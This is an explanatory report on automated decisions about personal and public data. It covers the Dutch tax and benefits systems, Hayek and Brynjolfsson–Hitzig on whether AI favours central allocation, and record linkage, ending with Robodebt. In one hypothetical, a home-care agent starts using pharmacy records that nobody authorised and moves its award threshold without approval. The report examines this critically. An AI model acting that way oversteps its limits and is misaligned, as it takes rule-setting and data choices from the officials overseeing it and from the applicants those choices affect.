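# Autonomous AI decisions about the use of personal and public data

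## What the system decides, and what people still decide

Public bodies and companies use software to make decisions about individual people from records about them. A tax office works out what a person owes, a bank accepts or refuses a loan, and an employer's software ranks job applicants. In some countries this has long been routine. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes the Dutch child benefit scheme, where a computer decided 77% of cases in 2014, and Dutch income tax, where computers settle about 90% of the 11 million returns that people file each year. Officials handle the rest, mostly because a fraud rule has flagged the case or because the database lacks some of the facts.

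Those percentages don't fully measure how much a system decides. Even when a computer settles nine tax returns in ten, people have chosen the tax rate, the list of deductions, and which employers must report wages. Measuring the system's role requires identifying who settles each part of the decision.

### Use and allocation

Personal data is information that relates, directly or indirectly, to an identified or identifiable person. Under the definition in ISO/IEC's international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a meter reading with no name on it is personal data if someone could reasonably trace it to the person who lives at the address. "Public data" is a looser term. It can mean either records that public bodies hold, such as tax returns, most of which are confidential, or information open to anyone, such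 as a register of companies. Both meanings overlap with personal data. For example, a land register that anyone may search contains people's names.

A use decision determines whether someone may collect, link, share or use data for a given purpose, as when a school decides whether the bus company may have its pupils' home addresses. An allocation decision uses data to determine who gets something scarce, such as money, care, work or credit. The local council makes one when it decides which of those pupils get a free bus pass.

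An allocation often depends on a decision about data use that somebody made years earlier. When a Dutch baby is born, the municipality registers the birth, and the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays child benefit, under what amounts to a standing subscription. The Bank's computer prepares the application, and in a standard case the parents only have to check it. News of the award then goes to another body, whose computers start preparing a means-tested supplement. The decision to allow birth records to be used this way was made long before, for all families at once.

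### Seven steps

Both kinds of decision go through seven steps, though one person in a small office may take several of them. Software takes a step when its output, rather than a person's choice, determines the result.

1. Set the aim. Somebody has to say what the decision is for: keeping frail people out of hospital, perhaps, or spending no more than last year. Software takes this step only if it picks the goal or changes it.
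2. Choose the data. People usually fix a list of sources in advance. Software takes the step when it selects the records to consult, for example by searching a store of files for whatever looks relevant.
3. Infer something about the person. This can be trivial, like working out a child's age from a birth date. It can also be a guess, like the chance that a borrower will miss a payment. When software evaluates or predicts someone's health, reliability or behaviour from data about them, that is profiling.
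4. Set the rule or threshold. A threshold is the score at which the outcome switches, say from refusal to approval. Software takes the step when it works out the switching point. The answer is less clear where people fix a budget and a program calculates how low a score the budget can cover.
5. Decide the case. The rule meets one applicant, and software takes the step when its output becomes the outcome.
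6. Carry it out. Software pays the money, books the carer, releases the file or cuts off the benefit.
7. Review it. A person who hears an objection may override the system, which means replacing its output with a different decision. Software takes the step if it confirms or corrects earlier decisions with nobody looking.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed an earlier list of four classes of function that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. These correspond roughly to choosing the data, inferring, deciding the case and carrying out the decision. In a benefits office, the aim, the rule and the review deserve separate treatment because usually a legislature sets the aim, a data team sets the rule and an appeals body conducts the review, and none of them handles cases as they arrive.

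Software can take over one step of a decision and leave the others to people. *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration* (Røhl, 2023) describes a range from software that gathers and presents data to an official, through software that also suggests a decision, to software that decides with no official involved. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues) gives a more detailed range for American unemployment insurance, where an adjudicator has to establish whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and lost the job through no fault of their own. It ranks possible uses of AI by their probable influence on the outcome. Text recognition that makes a scanned form readable is near the bottom. Summarising and translating documents, checking draft decisions for errors, grouping similar cases, flagging claims as suspected fraud, and preparing a preliminary decision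 for an adjudicator to review all rank higher. Software that decides the whole claim is at the top.

Martin and colleagues conclude that safeguards should increase with a tool's rank on this scale, and that using AI should not by itself trigger all of them. This seems right but incomplete, because the scale orders tools by *probable* influence, and a tool ranked low can still decide a case. If software misreads a wage slip and nobody checks the result against the original, the claimant fails the earnings test before any adjudicator has exercised judgement.

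Even when a person must approve an action, it may be impossible to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats approval and reversibility as separate questions. For example, an official may insist on approving every payment but have no practical way to recover one after it is made.

### Two meanings of "without human direction"

People who say a system decides without human direction may mean either of two things. With case-level autonomy, the system decides individual cases, but people set the aim and the rules. With aim-level autonomy, the system itself chooses what to pursue or which rules to apply. The Dutch tax computers have case-level autonomy over most returns but no aim-level autonomy, since people decide what counts as income and what rate applies to it.

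ISO/IEC call a system *automated* if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions, and *autonomous* only if it can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. By these definitions, the tax computers and a driverless taxi that goes where its passenger asks are automated but not autonomous.

Other definitions are less strict. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a Bavarian research institute on digital transformation, compares ISO/IEC's wording with definitions from acatech, the German academy of engineering, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under the acatech and NIST definitions, a system is autonomous if it can work out for itself how to reach a given goal. The split predates language models. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) already distinguished autonomy as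 generating one's own goals from autonomy as not depending on others.

Recent work on AI agents mostly measures something close to the case-level sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Its scale has five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator does the long-range planning and calls on the agent for help, while an observer leaves the work to the agent. Because the paper defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, even an agent at the top of the scale gets its aim from the user, although an agent that plans over a long period will make many smaller choices about what to pursue.

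*Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales of autonomy, reports that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. One of those scales reserves "full autonomy" for a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control. Many systems that fall short of that standard could still decide individual cases alone, as the Dutch ones did in 2014, so the finding is not evidence that people still decide who gets a benefit.

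A vague instruction blurs the boundary between the two levels. An agent told to "clear the backlog fairly" needs a working definition of "fairly" before it can rank any files, and the definition it adopts is a rule that no person chose. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats the complexity of an agent's goals and its autonomy as separate properties, so the difficulty of a task does not show who set the rules. A system can pursue a very complicated goal that people specified in full.

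### Three kinds of system

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems that governments call AI into five classes. Three kinds are enough to discuss who decides: fixed rules that people write, a predictor that learns from past records, and a language-model agent, which is a language model that uses software tools to do things such as search files or make payments.

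When a system applies fixed rules, people decide everything except the result in each case. Legislators write the law and programmers turn it into code, which gives the programmers discretion, the authority to choose among several lawful outcomes by judgement. Dutch caseworkers used to have a lot of discretion. Zouridis and colleagues write that detailed rules were scarce and informal office customs filled the gap, so women students received smaller study grants because officials assumed they could sew their own clothes. Code ends such practices, or at least makes them visible. The people who interpret the law now do so once, for everybody, without seeing a case.

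Mistakes in an automated system can affect everyone whose case it decides. Rystrøm and colleagues report that failures in the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California typically happened because programmers had coded rules wrongly or the software distorted the policy. A correctly coded rule can also do harm. For example, a rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months may exclude women on maternity leave. Røhl notes that where the law requires an authority to weigh individual circumstances, the authority cannot leave the decision to a system that is unable to depart from its rules. How much discretion caseworkers have lost is disputed. Zouridis and colleagues themselves cite Dutch research which found that frontline staff still exercise discretion, though out of sight, and they accept that staff who enter the facts can sometimes still influence the result.

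To build a predictor, people choose an outcome to predict and a set of past records, and a fitting procedure, rather than a person, finds the weights that best connect the two. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and converts the sum into a probability. An expert can read the weights, but people still have to decide separately what should happen to a family that scores 17.

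The choice of past records can matter more than any line of code. People at Amazon chose ten years of résumés to train a tool for screening job applicants, and the tool learned to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. No one had written such a rule, and an auditor could not have found it in one place, because the model had learned it from many weak signals. Amazon scrapped the tool.

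With a language-model agent, people have fewer fixed points at which to make decisions. They write an instruction in ordinary language, grant access to certain tools and specify where the agent must stop for approval. Until it reaches such a point, the agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it can decide which data to use for each applicant. With the other two kinds of system, people have usually chosen the data in advance. Feng and colleagues stress that where the agent must stop is a design decision, separate from how capable it is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each action, or let one that can only use a calculator run unsupervised.

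Governments have only begun to use AI agents. Rystrøm and colleagues cite Estonia's Bürokratt as an early example. It began as a hand-coded chatbot, and its developers are adding a language model that can query the state's databases. New York City's MyCity chatbot, by contrast, only answered questions. It wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, but it could not move the money. An agent with payroll access could have moved it, which is why Rystrøm and colleagues want officials to monitor agents while they run instead of checking results afterwards.

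The kind of system may matter less than how far the automation goes. Røhl interviewed 43 people in Danish public administration and found that most of the benefits and risks they described depended on the degree of automation, and few on the technique. But he published in 2023, when agents that choose their own steps were only starting to appear, so his interviewees' experience may not apply to them.

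### One application, step by step

Ruth Dale, an invented applicant, is 81, has had two falls, and asks her county for help at home. The county uses a predictor and gives either four or ten hours of care a week. Real home-care systems use longer assessments, and staff cannot always change the result.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Set the aim | The county council wants frail people to live safely at home for as long as they can | People |
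| Choose the data | Managers pick the application form and the hospital's record of falls, after the hospital agrees to share it | People |
| Infer something | A model trained on past applicants puts her chance of a hospital stay within a year at 34% | Software |
| Set the threshold | Managers award ten hours at 30% or above, and four hours below it | People |
| Decide the case | 34% is above 30%, so the award is ten hours, and no one looks at the file | Software |
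| Carry it out | The system books a care agency and sends the letter | Software |
| Review it | Ruth objects that she needs help at night; a caseworker reads the file, agrees and raises the award to fourteen hours | A person |

The county's system has case-level autonomy over the first award and no aim-level autonomy. Counting rows would be a poor way to measure its power, though, because the managers' choice of threshold can change an award. They had never heard of Ruth, but if they had set the threshold at 35%, the same records and the same estimate would have given her four hours a week instead of ten.

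The county could instead have a caseworker sign each award at the fifth step. She decides the case if she reads the file and can award a different number of hours. But if she has forty files to sign before lunch, the software probably still decides, even if her name is on the letter. The law has its own test for telling these situations apart.

The change is larger if the county replaces the predictor with an agent and tells it to keep people safe within the year's budget. In October the agent starts consulting pharmacy records, which no manager had listed. In November, with money running short, it moves the threshold to 35%. The agent has now chosen the data and set the rule, and it already has some aim-level autonomy because it is choosing which rules to apply. It is still more or less pursuing the council's aim. That would change if it began to put the budget ahead of safety whenever the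 two conflict, because the council never voted for that priority.

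## Deciding whether central allocation by AI would pay

Ruth Dale's caseworker learned from her objection that she needed help at night. Neither the application form nor the hospital's record of falls contained that fact, so the county's software could not use it. Economists have argued for about a century over whether a central body can collect enough such facts to allocate things well. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known argument that it cannot. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case and gives a mathematical model of when moving control to the centre creates more value.

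### The planning board

The argument began over socialism. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a state which owned all the factories could not allocate resources efficiently. Nobody would be buying and selling machines, so machines would have no market price, and a planner could not tell which use of a machine was worth most. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already shown that the right prices for a socialist economy were the solution to a system of equations. Hayek and Lionel Robbins replied that nobody could solve thousands of simultaneous equations in practice.

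In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to avoid solving the equations. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes a scheme in which the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set their prices. The board could start with any prices, then raise a price whenever demand exceeded supply and lower it whenever supply exceeded demand, until the two matched. Factory managers would take the prices as given and choose how to produce. Even this plan left many decisions to the managers. The board had to notice shortages and surpluses, but it did not have to know any factory's costs.

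Lerner (1936), in *A Note on Socialist Economics*, objected to Lange's instruction that managers produce at the level where the price equals the lowest average cost. Suppose a state bakery has more ovens than it needs. One more loaf costs 50 pence in flour and labour and sells for 60, but the average cost, counting the ovens, is 80. Under Lange's rule, the bakery would bake less until the price rose to 80, although people would have paid 60 for bread that cost 50 to make. Lerner's rule tells every producer to use the cheapest method and to make any extra unit whose price covers its marginal cost, the cost of that unit alone. The bakery would therefore keep baking, even if it ran at a loss overall.

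### Hayek's objection

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, moved the dispute from solving the equations to finding the facts that go into them. He wrote that if one mind had all the facts about resources and preferences, working out the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. But those facts are always spread among many people, who hold different and often contradictory pieces. An economist who assumes that one mind has them all leaves out the problem that has to be solved.

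Hayek granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone next week. Hayek thought such facts were as useful to society as knowledge of a better technique.

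Hayek gave two reasons why a central board could not simply collect the facts that people know locally. First, compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be exactly what matters for the decision. Second, economic problems arise because circumstances change, and a board that gathered all the facts before issuing orders would adapt too slowly. He concluded that the person on the spot has to make the decision.

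That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that they can learn it from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin goes up. Manufacturers on the other side of the world then use less tin, and hardly any of them need to know about the mine.

Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, reports that Lange received an earlier article of Hayek's in the summer of 1940, promised a reply for the autumn, and answered the argument only a quarter of a century later. In *The Computer and the Market*, an essay published in 1967, Lange wrote that if he were starting again he would put the equations on an electronic computer and have the answer in less than a second. He called the market a slow, pre-electronic computing device, but conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer and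 that a large enough machine might cost too much.

This is a good answer to Robbins but a poor one to Hayek's 1945 argument. A computer can solve the equations only after somebody has written them down, which takes the knowledge that Hayek said nobody could assemble. In a May 2023 Twitter thread, quoted in Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu asked whether Hayek would have been happy with central planning if planners had far more computing power. In an article the next month, Acemoglu (2023) called the idea of planning by AI only a superficial critique of Hayek, who cared about the creation of information as much as its use.

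### A headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat the dispute as a question about ownership. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, and one of their examples is a chain of cafes. The three parties first agree who will own the cafes. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the money the business earns.

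They divide it by the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory. Each party's share is the average of what it adds by joining the business, taken over every order in which the three parties could join one at a time. The two managers cannot do business with each other unless headquarters has joined.

Because each party receives only part of what its effort produces, all of them hold back. Surplus is what the business earns minus the cost of everyone's effort, and the better arrangement is the one that produces more of it, by giving people stronger reasons to make an effort. Two quantities decide how strong those reasons are:

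- λ, the coordination gain, is the factor by which extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafes together. It is at least 1.
- α, local autonomy, is the share of the value of her effort that a manager could still realise if she ran her own cafe without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Now compare a manager's incentives under the two arrangements. She joins before headquarters in half of the possible orders, joins second, just after headquarters, in a sixth of them, and joins last in a third. What she adds by joining last is the same whoever owns the cafes. If headquarters owns them, she can earn nothing alone, but her effort alongside headquarters is worth λ times as much, which contributes λ/6. If she owns her cafe, she loses the coordination gain in that pairing and can fall back on running the place herself, which contributes 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership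 gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or, multiplying by six, when

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters' incentive is always stronger when it owns the cafes. So if λ exceeds 1 + 3α, everybody tries harder under central ownership and the surplus is larger. If a manager could realise half the value of her effort alone (α = 0.5), coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 2.5. If she could realise none of it alone (α = 0), any gain from coordination is enough.

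The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails when α = 0.5 and λ = 2, but central ownership might still produce more surplus, for example if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a chain should leave its cafes to the managers.

### Knowledge that stays with the manager

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point about local knowledge to the model by treating what each manager knows as a second asset, without which her cafe produces nothing. Suppose this knowledge cannot be transferred. If headquarters owns both cafes but only one manager works with it, it can run only her cafe, so owning the other adds nothing to what they can produce together. Headquarters has the same incentive whoever owns the cafes, while each manager has a stronger one if she owns hers. So if local knowledge cannot be transferred, the joint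 surplus is higher when the managers own the physical assets that go with it than when headquarters owns them. This result, their Proposition 2, holds however large λ is.

If the knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own it along with the cafe, and the earlier condition applies again. Much therefore depends on how much local knowledge AI can transfer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways it does this. Software can read paper archives and operating records, use transcripts and recordings of experts' work to learn skills they never wrote down, and find patterns that no person knew, as fraud detectors do. They suggest that an analyst at Walmart's head office, with detailed sales data, may now know more than a shopkeeper about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream.

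That example is less convincing than it looks, because sales data record only what people bought, while a shopkeeper who chats with her customers also hears what they wanted and could not find. The same is true of Ruth. The county could add a question about nights to its form, and the software would then have every applicant's answer. But somebody first had to discover that nights mattered, and in Ruth's case a caseworker did so by reading an objection. This is the creation of information that Acemoglu had in mind. AI can make a fact easy to pass on once somebody has recorded it, and the model starts from facts that a manager already has.

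### A hundred managers

Hayek also doubted that one mind could take in everything even if the facts did reach it. To represent this, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N managers and let headquarters process only K of their assets. Only those K produce a coordination gain. If all the managers are alike, central ownership yields more surplus whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With two managers and K = 2, this reduces to 1 + 3α. For a chain of 100 cafes with α = 0.5, the second bracket is 1 + 0.5 × 101/99, or about 1.51. The coordination gain then has to exceed about 15.1 if headquarters can process ten cafes (N/K = 10), or about 1.5 if it can process all hundred. The table gives the thresholds for other values.

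| Cafes headquarters can process, out of 100 | λ must exceed, if α = 0 | if α = 0.5 | if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 15.1 | 20.2 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

A business in which coordination makes effort fifteen times as valuable is hard to imagine, but a gain of one and a half times is more plausible. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K because models can process hundreds of pages at once and find relevant facts in very large databases, both faster and more cheaply than before. But they don't measure λ or α for any industry, so the formula shows the direction of AI's effect, not whether any particular chain has passed the threshold at which central allocation would pay.

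This condition is also sufficient but not necessary. It relies on the strong simplifying assumptions that the coordination gain is the same whichever cafes headquarters combines and however many there are, that processing capacity costs nothing, and that headquarters may fail to process a cafe but never processes one wrongly.

The model also compares two ownership arrangements, and managers' effort counts towards the surplus in both. AI's only role is to make knowledge transferable and raise K. A headquarters could own everything and have its staff decide each case, or a small local office could own its files and let software decide every case. So even if the model clearly favoured central ownership, that would not be an argument for letting AI decide individual cases on its own.

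### Evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take their most detailed evidence from American retailing, starting long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a system from headquarters that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said the manager's job was to carry out the plan and no longer included planning. Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its software was generating each store's orders automatically, and decisions about what to stock had moved from people in the stores to managers at head office in Arkansas.

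Wider figures show the same trend. Businesses with a single shop accounted for roughly half of retail sales and employment in 1977 and a third in 2007. The four largest firms' share of retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across industries, firms that invest more heavily in information technology have grown larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

These figures fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. A large firm can leave many decisions to its branches, so a rise in market share does not show that decisions have moved to the centre. Cheap imports or lax merger control could also have helped big chains grow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the evidence consistent with their account but warn that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. They leave it to later research to establish whether firms that adopt AI centralise authority. The two case histories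 are better evidence on that point, but there are only two, and both companies sell standard goods to customers who can shop elsewhere.

Central control can also leave somebody worse off even when it increases the total surplus. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives an example with a wholesaler and a retailer. At first each has knowledge that the other needs, so they split the revenue equally. Both hold back some effort, and the total surplus is 3/16, half of it for each. Technology then gives the wholesaler everything the retailer knew, so the wholesaler can hire the retailer for just enough to cover the cost of her effort. Revenue doubles and the total surplus rises by a third, to 1/4, but the retailer's share falls from 3/32 to nothing and the wholesaler receives the entire surplus.

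### Reasons to keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that work against centralisation. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as what a person reads in someone's face or voice. Software that learns from past data does worse on rare cases than on common ones because it has few examples of them. A distant controller may also react too slowly. A rover on Mars, for example, has to steer itself because radio signals take minutes to arrive. Laws can require human oversight or forbid a large pool of data, even where pooling would be efficient. People may also simply prefer a human judge.

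Of these forces, delay matters little when allocating care or money, because a home-care award can wait a day. Rare cases matter a great deal, because a standard award often serves people with unusual needs worst. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. They may be right, but in a national benefit scheme even a small share of cases affects many people.

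AI may also make the centre's job harder. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines acting in the economy create new contingencies for other machines to consider. An essay on a University at Buffalo website calls central planning by AI impossible, because the planner would have to model every other AI, including those AIs' models of one another. "Impossible" seems too strong, since a planner could do well enough with a rough model. Still, K would have to keep growing for the planner to do as well as before.

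In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb questions which way knowledge moves. He points out that a franchise's headquarters has plenty of unwritten knowledge of its own, about marketing and supply chains, while the local manager often works from a manual. If AI can transfer unwritten knowledge, it can give the manager what headquarters knows. A restaurant owner could then forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might not need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge could flow this way, but they think the centre keeps its advantage where coordination matters a lot.

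In the model, a better-equipped manager has a higher α. With a hundred cafes, raising α from 0 to 1 roughly doubles the threshold, whereas raising K from 10 to 100 cuts it to a tenth. On those numbers, giving managers better tools would not offset a large gain in headquarters' capacity. Goldfarb's other objection is stronger. Platforms such as Shopify coordinate payments and logistics for many small sellers who still make their own business decisions. In the model, the full coordination gain appears in a cafe's dealings with a single manager only if headquarters owns the cafe. If a platform can supply most of that gain without owning anything, the case for central ownership is much weaker.

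Goldfarb also expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. Acemoglu had predicted nearly the opposite in 2023, when he saw Google and Microsoft leading the technology and imagined much of humanity getting its information from one model. He wanted regulation to keep information and power dispersed. Goldfarb seems closer to right about access to the models, but access to a model does not bring access to records. A cafe owner can rent the same model as a chain and still lack the sales data from the chain's other 99 cafes, and a caseworker's assistant cannot open a ministry's tax files.

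### When the centre is a government

Goldfarb doubts that a model of one organisation supports conclusions about command economies, and there are good reasons to share his doubt when the headquarters is a ministry. A cafe chain counts its surplus in money, but a ministry has to weigh ten hours of care for Ruth against a wheelchair for somebody else, with no sale to show which is worth more. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (July 2026), Acemoglu raised this difficulty for people who want to settle conflicts of value by adding up everyone's wellbeing, asking who decides how to convert different people's gains into one unit. More data and a higher K do not settle this question, because somebody still has to choose the weights, and control over that choice is a political matter.

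A retail chain such as Walmart also operates inside a market. Hayek observed that even a large factory keeps going because it can buy whatever it unexpectedly needs from outside. Walmart pays market prices for its lorries, and it loses customers if its head office stocks the wrong things. A government that is the only provider of home care gets no such warning, because its users can't switch to another provider. Walmart's success is therefore weak evidence that a government could plan well without a market.

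The model also assumes that the three parties agree on the ownership arrangement at the start and that each can bargain over the proceeds. But Ruth did not negotiate with the county and cannot take her claim to a competitor. Claimants may also change their behaviour to suit a formula once they know it, which would make the centre's records less reliable.

A ministry has to pay to collect the data and run the computers, both of which are free in the model. It can also get cases wrong, as the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California did. A realistic estimate would subtract these losses from the coordination gain.

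Acemoglu's main worry in 2023 was power. He argued that concentrating authority at the centre would be dangerous even if AI could do all the calculating and data collection that markets do now. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin knew enough about the region's grain and used that knowledge to take as much of it as possible, so the famine was not caused by missing information or miscalculation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that economic centralisation can concentrate political power, but they discuss this outside their model. In the model, headquarters has a reason to use its knowledge well, because its income depends on what the managers produce and on their agreement to work with it. A government that can seize the harvest lacks part of this incentive, because it does not need the producers' agreement.

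## Assembling and linking the records

A government that wants to allocate care or money centrally rarely has all the facts in one file. Ruth Dale's county holds her application, and the hospital holds her record of falls. Before software can use the two together, somebody has to confirm that they are about the same woman. This is called record linkage, and a mistake in it affects every later step.

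### Matching on a number or a name

Linkage is easiest when both bodies hold the same identifier, such as a health-service number. The computer joins two records only if the numbers agree. Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic record linkage*, call this deterministic linkage. It fails when a clerk mistypes the number or leaves it out.

Without a common identification number, records can be linked by requiring names to match exactly, but this misses many genuine pairs. Sayers and colleagues give an example with two files on the same four people, where exact matching on first and last name links only one of them. The other three are missed because of capital letters, hyphens, nicknames and misspellings. Variant spellings are especially common in names from ethnic minorities, so exact matching will miss more links for some groups than for others.

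### Weighing the evidence

The usual alternative is to give credit for partial agreement. LIMSWiki's *Record linkage* traces the statistical method to a 1959 article by Howard Newcombe, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned into a formal theory in 1969. For each field, such as surname or date of birth, the method needs two probabilities:

- m is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. Typing errors and changes of name keep it below 1.
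- u is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. It measures coincidence, so it is high for sex and very low for date of birth.

A field adds a weight of log₂(m/u) if it agrees and log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative, if it differs. Each point added to the sum doubles the odds that the records belong together. The sum must also include a starting weight for the odds of a match before anyone compares the fields.

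Suppose the hospital has 100,000 patients, exactly one of whom is Ruth. The county's file has "Ruth Dale", and one hospital record has "Ruthie Dale" with the same date of birth. Suppose also that each field agrees in 95% of pairs of records that belong to the same person, and that two different patients share a surname one time in 1,000, a date of birth one time in 10,000 and a first name one time in 100.

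| Evidence | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | log₂(1/99,999) | −16.6 |
| Surname agrees | log₂(0.95/0.001) | +9.9 |
| Date of birth agrees | log₂(0.95/0.0001) | +13.2 |
| First name differs | log₂(0.05/0.99) | −4.3 |
| Total | | +2.2 |

A total weight of W corresponds to a probability of 2^W/(1 + 2^W), here about 82%. If the county instead searches a national file of ten million people, the starting weight drops to −23.3, the total to −4.5 and the probability to about 4%, although the two records have not changed. In a file that large, roughly one stranger will share Ruth's surname and birthday by chance. A method that works in one hospital can therefore fail badly when a ministry applies it to a whole country.

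Somebody also has to choose a cut-off. Fellegi and Sunter used two. The computer links pairs above the upper cut-off, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a clerk. They showed that this leaves the fewest pairs for clerks to review, given the rates of false and missed links that the agency will accept. At 82%, Ruth's pair would probably go to a clerk, who could phone her. An agency that doesn't want to use clerks can set a single cut-off, but then it has to accept or reject each doubtful pair without review.

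Adding the weights for different fields assumes that agreement on one field doesn't affect the chance of agreement on another. *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm* (Resnick, 2017) explains why this is often false. Names vary by ethnicity, so two strangers with the same first name are more likely than two random strangers to share a last name. Adding both weights counts some of the evidence twice, which makes a false link between the strangers' records more likely.

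Comparing every record in one file of 10,000 people with every record in another of the same size takes 100 million comparisons, so agencies usually compare records only within blocks, such as regions. With ten equal regions, the number falls to 10 million. But if someone's two records list different regions because she moved, they are never compared.

Clerks would not necessarily do better. Slides in Eustat's *Record Linkage* report a false-match rate of 5% for an operation in which 3,000 clerks did the matching. By 1990, computers made 75% of the matches, 200 clerks did the rest, and the false-match rate had fallen to 0.2%.

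A low rate of false links can still harm many people. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, includes an example pair of records with a match probability of about 0.999. Most officials would accept that link without checking it, but if one link in a thousand is false, linking the records of 10 million people attaches the wrong record to 10,000 of them. Their files then contain somebody else's wages or diagnosis, and they may not find out until a decision goes against them.

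### The right person and the wrong fact

Joined records can mislead even when every link is correct, because each body collected its data for its own purpose. A tax office may add up income over a year while a benefits office counts it by the fortnight. The two may also define "income" differently, and a tax record can cover one person while a means test can cover a couple.

In Australia, comparing income records that covered different periods produced false debts on a very large scale. The Department of Human Services devised the scheme that became known as Robodebt, and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to 2010–11. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, compared people's income in tax records with the income they had reported while claiming.

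The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives the claimants' account of what allegedly happened next. Centrelink notified the person of the discrepancy in income and asked them to check, confirm or update their income information. Where it had no evidence of when the person had earned the money, it spread the tax office's figure evenly over fortnights, recalculated the benefit and claimed the difference as a debt. Some people paid, while others were pursued by debt collectors or lost their tax refunds.

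Take someone who earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, loses the job, and has no income during 13 fortnights on benefit. Averaging over the year's 26 fortnights shows A$1,000 in each. Under a simplified rule, benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. The computer therefore concludes that Centrelink overpaid by

0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$425 a fortnight,

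or A$5,525 over the 13 fortnights. The true debt is zero.

A second person earned A$1,000 every fortnight all year and hid it during the same 13 fortnights on benefit, so he does owe A$5,525. Both people have an annual income of A$26,000, so no person or algorithm could tell them apart from the annual totals. The totals leave out when each person earned the money, which is the kind of detail that Hayek expected statistics to lose. Payslips or bank statements would show it.

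Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, made a similar criticism in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Averaging assumed stable earnings through the year, which is unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

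### The missing checks

A caseworker who sees a mismatch can ask for payslips before claiming a debt. Robodebt raised debts without that evidence, so recipients had to show that their income differed from the average it had used. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) contrasts this with a Swedish student welfare programme, where case officers explained how income had varied over the year and gave students an immediate chance to correct mistakes.

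Appeals did little to make up for the missing evidence. Tribunals often threw out debts that relied on averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the government continued the scheme. *The Automated Welfare State* reports that tribunals corrected only 0.05% of robodebts. An appeal helps only the person who brings it, and many people on benefits lack the money or confidence to appeal.

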